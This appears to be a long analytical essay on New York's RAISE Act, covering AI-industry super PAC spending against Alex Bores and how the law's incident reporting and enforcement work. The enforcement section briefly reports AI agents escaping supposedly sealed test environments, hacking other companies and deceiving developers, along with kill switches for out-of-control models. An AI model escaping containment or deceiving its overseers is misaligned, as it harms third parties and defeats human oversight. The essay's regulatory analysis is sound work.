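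The super PAC's founders spoke of $100 million, but donors had given only half of that by the end of the year. Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. The AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, reported that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had each personally given $12.5 million. This is the same $25 million, which the filing attributes equally to the firm's two founders.

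OpenAI is not among the donors, although critics often describe the network as OpenAI's. The network's two leaders are Josh Vlasto, a former aide to Senator Chuck Schumer and Governor Andrew Cuomo, and Zac Moffatt, a Republican strategist. An opinion article in Common Dreams said that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global affairs chief, had reportedly picked them both. If so, the company was closer to the network than the filing suggests.

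According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead the network's $100 million campaign, which would support AI-friendly politicians and align itself with David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI. The network spends in Democratic races through its affiliate Think Big and in Republican races through another affiliate, American Mission.

### The first target and the first advertisements

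On 17 November, Leading the Future named Bores as its first target. Its leaders accused him of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country's lead in AI, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot* (2025). The Tech Oversight Project (2025) congratulated him the same day, saying the attacks bolstered his reputation on AI safety. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, wrote that Bores wasn't even close to being the frontrunner.

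Think Big released its first advertisement against him around 10 December, just after the Legislature had delivered the bill to Hochul. Gold's *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, for CNN, reported that the advertisement criticised him for wanting to regulate AI at the state level. It cost nearly $120,000. Leading the Future didn't send Think Big its first $5 million until 15 December. Think Big's only other reported income that autumn was $500,000 from Ron Conway, the investor who had helped Hochul raise money, so his donation may have paid for the advertisement.

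Think Big's second advertisement, in January, said Bores had made hundreds of thousands of dollars at Palantir from "building and selling the tech for ICE", the federal immigration agency. City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026) noted that his time at the company overlapped with its ICE contract. The overlap doesn't show that he built anything for ICE. Bores said he had never worked on the contract, and his campaign wrote to Think Big demanding that it withdraw the claim. He also said he had left Palantir over its work with ICE, though the controversy had begun well before he left.

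The attack also exposed Leading the Future to a charge of hypocrisy, because press reports had listed Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, among its backers. Vlasto answered that Lonsdale had given to American Mission, the Republican affiliate. The 2025 filing is consistent with that, since it doesn't list Lonsdale among Leading the Future's donors. But both groups belonged to the same network, so few voters would have cared which one he gave to.

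Think Big first spent $326,000 on the Palantir advertisement. By 12 February the spending had reached $1 million, according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026). Think Big probably changed the subject because Manhattan Democrats were more likely to turn against a candidate over ICE than over a law regulating AI companies.

### An example to others, or a case for federal rules

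Critics thought Leading the Future was copying Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC. In 2024, Fairshake spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, and many people credited the group with producing the most pro-crypto Congress yet. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* described the attack on Bores as a similar attempt to warn other candidates. Alyssa Cass, who worked with the Bores campaign, said the intended message to members of Congress was that regulating AI would mean "complete political destruction" (Janssen, 2026, *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*).

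For a warning like this to work, the target has to lose and other politicians have to believe that the money was the reason. It therefore makes sense to pick someone likely to lose anyway. Brown was a Democrat in a Republican state, and Bores was an underdog. Neither defeat alone shows that the advertisements caused it.

Leading the Future said it wanted Congress to set one national standard. A spokesperson told Janssen that "any claim that we oppose regulation is flat wrong." Its conduct on RAISE gives this some support. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that the group opposed Bores's original proposal but went along with the version Hochul negotiated. Bores's plans for Congress also went much further than the final law. He proposed independent safety testing of powerful models, and Transformer reported that his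 plans included a possible kill switch, which he had left out of RAISE. A group that wanted light federal rules therefore had an ordinary reason to keep him out of Congress.

That explanation doesn't account for the scale of the spending. Bores was the only candidate Leading the Future had opposed, and by June it had spent more on his race than on any other. His main opponent, Lasher, would not have been much better for the group. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that Lasher had co-sponsored RAISE and supported a moratorium on building data centres. Brown and colleagues also described him as a supporter of the act. Neither account makes clear whether he preferred the June bill or Hochul's rewrite, but he was plainly not opposed to AI regulation.

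The critics' explanation accounts better for the $8 million. Leading the Future might still have preferred Lasher because he was less likely to make AI his main cause in Congress, but $8 million is a lot to pay for that difference. The sum was also affordable, at about 6% of the $140 million that Jenkins (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, gave as the network's size in August.

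By August the network had also endorsed 18 Republican candidates for state legislatures, and Moffatt had said that states "play a critical role in getting this right". This is compatible with wanting a single national standard, since friendly state legislators could hold off local rules until Congress acted.

### The money that came to help him

The largest group on Bores's side was the nonprofit Public First Action. Two former members of Congress, Oklahoma Democrat Brad Carson and Utah Republican Chris Stewart, founded it to counter Leading the Future. Public First Action's Democratic affiliate, Jobs and Democracy PAC, spent about $13 million supporting Bores.

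Bores's opponents had already spent $1.1 million attacking him when Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported the Anthropic-backed affiliate's first $450,000 for him on 19 February. These dates contradict Leading the Future's claim in June that "Anthropic and its allies" started the spending war.

Anthropic contributed to the spending indirectly. The company gave Public First Action $20 million in February and had given $40 million by August, about half of what the group said it had raised. Transformer has reported that these donations can't be used to influence elections. Carson told Brown and colleagues that his side had raised $30 million from other organisations before Anthropic gave anything, which would have been more than enough to pay for the Bores campaign. Still, a restricted donation can pay for a group's other work and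 free the rest of its money for advertisements.

The filings don't show how much of the money came from Anthropic or people connected to it. In the second quarter of 2026, Jobs and Democracy PAC received nearly $10 million from Public First Action, which as a nonprofit doesn't have to name its donors. It got another $3.3 million from the affiliated Public First PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Much of Public First PAC's money came from Anthropic executives and employees, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

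Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, set up his own super PAC, You Can Push Back, and spent $3.3 million. He said he acted because of "OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates". AI workers and people with links to effective altruism and AI safety backed a third group, DREAM NYC, which spent $2.5 million.

Many reporters described the race as a fight between OpenAI and Anthropic. Molly White, an independent researcher, said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the hostility mirrored the two companies' commercial rivalry. But not all OpenAI employees sided with their bosses. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* listed 21 donations from OpenAI employees directly to Bores's campaign, worth $57,500, alongside $186,000 from Anthropic employees and $73,800 from Google employees.

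### Adding up the spending

Published totals differ mostly because reporters counted at different times. Much of the money arrived in the last few weeks.

| When | Against Bores | For Bores |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February | $1.1 million | $450,000 |
| About the start of June | $4.17 million | $5.5 million |
| 17 June | $7.6 million | More than $10 million, plus Larsen's pledge of about $3.5 million |
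| Around the vote | $8.15 million | $19.4 million |

The last row comes from The Verge Today, which credited Transformer for the figure in Bores's favour. The two amounts total about $27.5 million. Jenkins, using White's tracker, gave a similar figure of nearly $19 million from three groups, plus $285,000 from a late entrant, Guardrails Alliance. Leading the Future claimed that five groups had spent $21 million for Bores, more than either count.

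The total for Bores could be slightly too high. White's itemised list on Citation Needed includes at least three entries of exactly $294,142 from Jobs and Democracy PAC on 15 June. These may be separate purchases or duplicates. Even if two were duplicates, Bores's allies would still have spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future.

That ratio overstates how lopsided the contest was, because the $27 million covers only the AI super PACs. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, also put at least $10 million into supporting Lasher, Bores's main opponent. Together, Bloomberg and Leading the Future spent at least $18 million against Bores or for Lasher, close to the $19.4 million on Bores's side.

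### Why Bores lost

On election night, Our Town Downtown, a local newspaper, reported an unofficial count of 39.1% for Lasher and 34% for Bores. Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, came third with 10.8%. With 87% of the votes counted, Transformer reported Bores at 35%, four points behind Lasher.

Lasher's advantages are enough to explain the size of the margin. He had worked for Nadler, who wanted him as his successor, and had been Hochul's director of policy. Both endorsed him. Hochul's endorsement may have had nothing to do with RAISE, since Lasher had worked for her. Bloomberg spent more promoting Lasher than Leading the Future spent attacking Bores.

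The Palantir advertisements may also have lost Bores votes, but the polls don't show a clear effect. An independent poll in April had him nine points behind. In May polls the gap was four points or less, and some had him ahead, even though Think Big had been attacking him for months. He might have done better without the attacks. The two super PAC networks' own polls are little help because they disagree. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reported that Public First's March polling had Bores leading and Leading the Future's did not.

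About $14 million of the spending in his favour came after the start of June, but he finished roughly where the less favourable May polls had put him. The late advertising may have had little effect, or it may only have offset the other side's advertising.

Some of Bores's allies argued that the attacks had helped him. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash had brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat. Odds on the betting market Kalshi offer some support for this. Bores's chance of winning rose from 10% in November to 31% on the day before the vote, while Lasher's rose from 61% to 68%. Part of this must reflect the other candidates' decline, but Bores gained much more from it than Lasher did. Bores also got extensive favourable national coverage. In November his campaign was already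 thanking the super PAC for its "partnership" in drawing attention to AI.

Calvin also took Leading the Future's silence about Bores's defeat as a sign that the group knew it wasn't responsible. That is weak evidence, because the group had other reasons not to celebrate. The winner had co-sponsored the law the group had complained about, and in his victory speech he told both AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

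Bores's rivals also attacked him over the outside money supporting him. Early in a debate on 4 June, Lasher suggested that Bores would be beholden to the technology interests backing him, according to Fortune (2026). Schlossberg told him he was in the middle of "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Bores had campaigned against AI billionaires but was now relying on other technology money, and the late surge in spending in his favour made that harder to explain.

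The available evidence can't separate these effects. Most likely, Leading the Future made Bores better known and turned his weak candidacy into a close race, but Lasher's endorsements and Bloomberg's money kept Lasher ahead. If so, the attack was a poor way to beat Bores, though it could still have frightened other politicians.

### What other legislators might have learned

Before the vote, Bores warned that the spending would deter state lawmakers and members of Congress from regulating AI. Afterwards, he told Jenkins that the race showed AI was "at the forefront" of politics.

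In an article on Encode AI's website, Calvin said that politicians no longer seemed particularly afraid of Leading the Future. Carson called the result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because his side had shown how much money it could raise. Both had reasons to present the defeat as a success, since Encode had worked on RAISE and Carson's group had just spent $13 million on a losing candidate.

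Legislators' own behaviour is better evidence, but there isn't much of it. The clearest example is Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill. He made AI super PAC money an issue in his campaign for the state Senate, won the day Bores lost, and told Axios that his focus on AI wouldn't change. This shows that one legislator wasn't intimidated, but not that he could have survived an attack like the one on Bores, the only candidate Leading the Future had opposed.

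Lasher was an assemblyman when Leading the Future attacked his colleague, and he neither disowned RAISE nor softened his position on data centres. But he was also the candidate who stood to gain most from the attack. Carson had said before the vote that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that "We win either way."

Fortune (2026) reported in mid-June, six months after Trump's executive order, that states were increasingly regulating AI, though with narrower bills than before. Fear of the super PACs could have contributed to the narrowing, as could Trump's threat to sue or the failure of earlier, broader bills such as SB 1047. The report came out before the primary, so it doesn't cover how legislators reacted to Bores's defeat.

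Deterrence is hard to detect because it mostly means that bills are never introduced. The New Republic reported fears that politicians would become more reluctant to act, but those fears are not evidence that they did. A legislator who dropped a bill to avoid a super PAC would be unlikely to admit it. A better test would compare how many legislators sponsored AI bills before and after the attack, in states with and without industry spending.

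The networks' records in other races don't help much either. Of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported, 25 had won their primaries and two had yet to face voters, according to an article that Rep. Ted Lieu's office republished. Public First Action had supported candidates in 11 races and lost only Bores's. Groups that mostly choose likely winners can build such records without changing many results.

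An ordinary state legislator would also face a different risk from the one Bores took. He was running in one of the country's wealthiest districts, with national coverage and donors eager to defend him. In a state legislative race, super PAC spending of far less than $8 million could overwhelm both candidates, and nobody has promised to match it. Public First planned to spend in 50 to 60 races by the end of the midterms, which would leave most legislators without its help. Meta's super PACs were prepared to spend $65 million on state-level candidates. Future Caucus reported that when Meta launched one of them in 2025, the group's Republican strategist said it wanted "state legislators who will champion our tech future". A legislator deciding whether to sponsor a similar bill may have more reason to worry about that money than about what happened to Bores.

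## How the law is being put into force

The new office in the Department of Financial Services took more preparation than anything else the sponsors won back in December 2025. By late November 2026 it had a name, a deputy director and a portal where developers could register. Developers' duties begin on 1 January 2027, so no company has yet had to file an incident report under the final law.

### The office and its money

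Hochul announced the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) on 13 January 2026, a week after Bores introduced the chapter amendment. She planned a bigger agency than the one in the amendment. According to National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026), DIGIT would coordinate the state's work on online safety and technology, including social media, algorithmic pricing and chatbots. Tech:NYC (2026), which had asked Hochul to veto RAISE, called the office "a forward-thinking move". In July, the governor's office promised that DIGIT would deal with large frontier developers first (EIN Presswire, *In the Finger Lakes Region, Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium*).

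The office's wider duties could bring it more staff and political influence, but they could also draw its attention away from frontier models once work on chatbots and social media begins.

Hochul announced the first full-time hire for the state's new AI oversight office on 21 September, a little over three months before the law takes effect. Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had run compliance at the Californian AI security company Theta Lake, became deputy director, according to Spangler (2026), *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. The state budget sets aside $10.4 million for computer systems and staff, but the state had not said how many people the office would eventually employ, according to Finance.ua's Ukrainian news report *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*.

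Large developers have to pay "pro rata shares" of the cost of administering the act, but not of DIGIT's work on other laws. The amendment doesn't specify what the shares are in proportion to. If the department recovered the whole $10.4 million equally from the five companies that MultiState expected the June bill to cover, each would pay about $2 million, twice the maximum fine for a first violation.

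DIGIT can write rules, fine companies that don't register, and share what it learns with other agencies. Only the Attorney General can sue a company for missing a report or ignoring its own framework. From 2028, DIGIT's yearly report will go to the governor, the leaders of both parties in each house, and the senior members of the two technology committees. A legislator who wanted to restore something from the June bill might be able to cite the report's recommendations.

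### What a large developer has to do

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue in 2026 plans to release a new frontier model in March 2027.

A company covered by the law must first register with the state. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November, and companies have until 1 January to use it, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Each company gives its business names, its New York offices, its main owners and three people the state can contact. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes or the company transfers ownership of the model.

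DIGIT must publish a list of registered companies. Anyone can check it for a well-known developer that is missing, but can't tell from it whether a lesser-known one has passed the computing threshold. A state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would act against companies that fail to register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The amendment lets DIGIT impose the $1,000 daily penalty only after notice and a hearing.

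The company must also have its framework on its website by 1 January. In the amendment's findings, published by the New York State Senate, legislators acknowledge that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice voluntarily, but complain that not all developers were providing consistent and sufficient information. For a company that already publishes a detailed framework, the main change is that the Attorney General can fine it for not following the document.

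The company must also send DIGIT its regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The Department of Financial Services has issued guidance setting quarterly deadlines for these summaries, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

When March comes, the company has to publish its transparency report no later than the day it releases the model. Besides the test summaries, the report includes basic facts such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. The company can put all this in the system card, a technical document developers often publish with a new model, so it may have little extra to write.

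A later update needs a new report only if it "substantially" modifies the model. The developer's framework has to explain how it decides whether an update meets that standard, which leaves much of the decision to the developer. A developer that improves a model a little every few weeks could argue that no single update was large enough to require a report.

### Reporting an incident

A company must report a critical safety incident to DIGIT within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the form will require the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The company can amend the report as it learns more. The short form partly addresses the earlier concern that a 72-hour deadline would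 distract engineers during an emergency.

The statute makes the 72-hour rule "subject to" the 24-hour rule for imminent danger, so a lawyer might argue that telling the police removes the need to report to the state. According to Infobae, DIGIT's official page rules out that reading by treating the 24-hour notice as an addition to the state report.

The system is less certain to catch the kind of incidents that worried people in 2026. Spangler noted that Hochul's September announcement followed several cases in which AI agents had broken out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. If such a break-in hurts nobody and does far less than $1 billion of damage, the model's developer has to report it only if the model deceived the developer in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. An agent that finds an unguarded route out of a test environment may not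 have deceived anyone. The June bill had a wider list of warning signs and might have required the developer to report the same break-in.

DIGIT must review the reports that developers send but is free to ignore those from the public.

### Why outsiders can't read the reports

The statute gives no reason for exempting incident reports from New York's freedom of information law, which lets anyone ask a state agency for its documents. The most likely reason is to protect trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, which neighbouring clauses let DIGIT consider before it shares a report with another agency. A report on how a model got round its monitoring could help someone reproduce the method. A company may also write more frankly if competitors and reporters won't see the report.

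Those are good reasons to withhold some reports, or parts of them, but weaker reasons to withhold them all, because the freedom of information law already lets agencies withhold trade secrets and information that could endanger people. The blanket exemption matters most for reports that contain neither and are merely embarrassing.

The public might first learn of a January 2027 incident a year later, as part of an anonymous total. Researchers and reporters could not check whether the company's public account matched its report to the state, whether it had reported on time, or whether DIGIT had failed to act on a warning. Unless the company speaks or the Attorney General sues, outsiders have to trust both the developer and the regulator.

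The law may also contain a drafting error. The exemption for summaries of internal-use risk cites section 1421, but the requirement that companies send them is in section 1422. Someone requesting the summaries could argue that the exemption doesn't apply, though a judge would probably see what the Legislature meant.

### The Attorney General's unit

On 17 November, Letitia James announced a unit to enforce AI laws, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which will lead her office's enforcement of RAISE. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's article *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026), the unit will be part of the Economic Justice Division and will also develop policy proposals and lend technical expertise to other investigations.

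Ten days after the announcement, the attorney general's office was still looking for lawyers to staff the unit, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). Besides RAISE, the unit will handle laws on data security, companion chatbots and AI-generated performers in advertisements.

The unit will depend on DIGIT for much of its information. Incident reports now go to DIGIT instead of the Attorney General, and DIGIT only has to "consider" passing them on. If DIGIT withholds a report, James may never learn of an incident that her lawyers would have investigated.

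In September her office also asked people who work at AI companies to send confidential complaints about dangerous or illegal conduct through a secure website. This partly makes up for the missing employee protections, but it doesn't stop a company from firing a worker it identifies as the source of a complaint.

Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* lists the laws that James said she might use, including the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which deals with hacking. That law may prove more useful to her than RAISE if an AI agent breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone. The article also says that RAISE, which James will enforce, was "drafted with direct support from" her office, but it doesn't specify which version.

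### What Hochul wants to add

At the September event, with both sponsors beside her, Hochul suggested that New York might need a kill switch for AI. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) described the switch as a way to isolate or shut down an advanced model acting out of control. She was following California, according to *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI* (Edwards, 2026), and two members of Congress had proposed a similar rule in July.

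This was quite a change for a governor who had removed the milder ban on releasing dangerous models. But in September she only raised the possibility, and Spangler mentioned no New York bill requiring such a switch.

On 10 November, the day the portal opened, Governor Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University. She also said she would explore stronger safety laws, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026). The state university system had announced in January that the centre had $30 million from private donors and $25 million from the state (SUNY, 2026). The centre will test advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks.

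"The stakes are too high to simply take AI companies at their word," Hochul said in a statement quoted in Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. But Engadget pointed out that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, which makes it a limited substitute for the outside audit that the sponsors dropped. It can't examine a model that a company still uses only in-house, and the final law gives neither the centre nor DIGIT a right to inspect one.

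The parents who campaigned for RAISE got more of what they wanted from a separate law. In October 2026 Hochul signed S9051-B/A10379-C, which restricts how chatbots may interact with minors. From June 2027 it will limit responses that are manipulative or sycophantic, or that encourage suicide or disordered eating, according to The Paypers.

### Illinois and its audits

Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027. It resembles the New York and California laws but also requires independent audits of whether companies comply. New York's sponsors had cut a similar requirement.

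The resemblance alone doesn't show that Illinois built on New York's work. Illinois could have taken the idea from SB 1047, from the expert group that advised Newsom, or from advocates who had worked in several states. The New York sponsors joined their counterparts elsewhere in a public statement in September 2026, so they were cooperating by then, but this doesn't show that anyone in Illinois worked from the RAISE text.

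Crowell & Moring argues that the New York, California and Illinois laws together have created a de facto national standard for reporting safety measures and critical incidents. A company active in all three states will have to meet the strictest part of each law: New York's 72-hour deadline, California's protections for employees and Illinois's audits. If it uses one framework nationwide, its Illinois auditor will check much the same document that New York can fine it for ignoring. New York could then benefit from an audit that its own law doesn't require, if its officials can see the results.

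### Threats from Washington

The government-relations firm ML Strategies found no public sign by February 2026 that Trump's task force for challenging state AI laws had acted. That finding is old, but in late November Crowell & Moring were still advising companies to prepare for 1 January. Their advice suggests that no court had blocked the law, though a suit could still be pending.

The White House hasn't softened its position. In September an official told Spangler that "the most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy". But RAISE is a less obvious target than it was, because a federal challenge to its disclosure rules would now be a challenge to California's as well.

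A company could also sue, perhaps using NetChoice's argument that the state can't compel developers to write about risks. It would have to weigh the risk of antagonising its new regulator against the benefit of escaping duties it may already be meeting in California. Even if a court struck down the framework requirement, the 72-hour reporting requirement could survive, because the amendment has a severability clause.

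Congress is the more serious threat, because a federal statute could override the whole law. Crowell & Moring wrote that public concern about AI had helped produce majorities in Congress that promise federal legislation. Such a law could replace the state rules with weaker ones, as much of the industry hoped in 2025, or set a minimum standard and let New York go further. If it only added a federal reporting system, and DIGIT accepted that in place of its own, companies would still have to send copies of their reports to the state.
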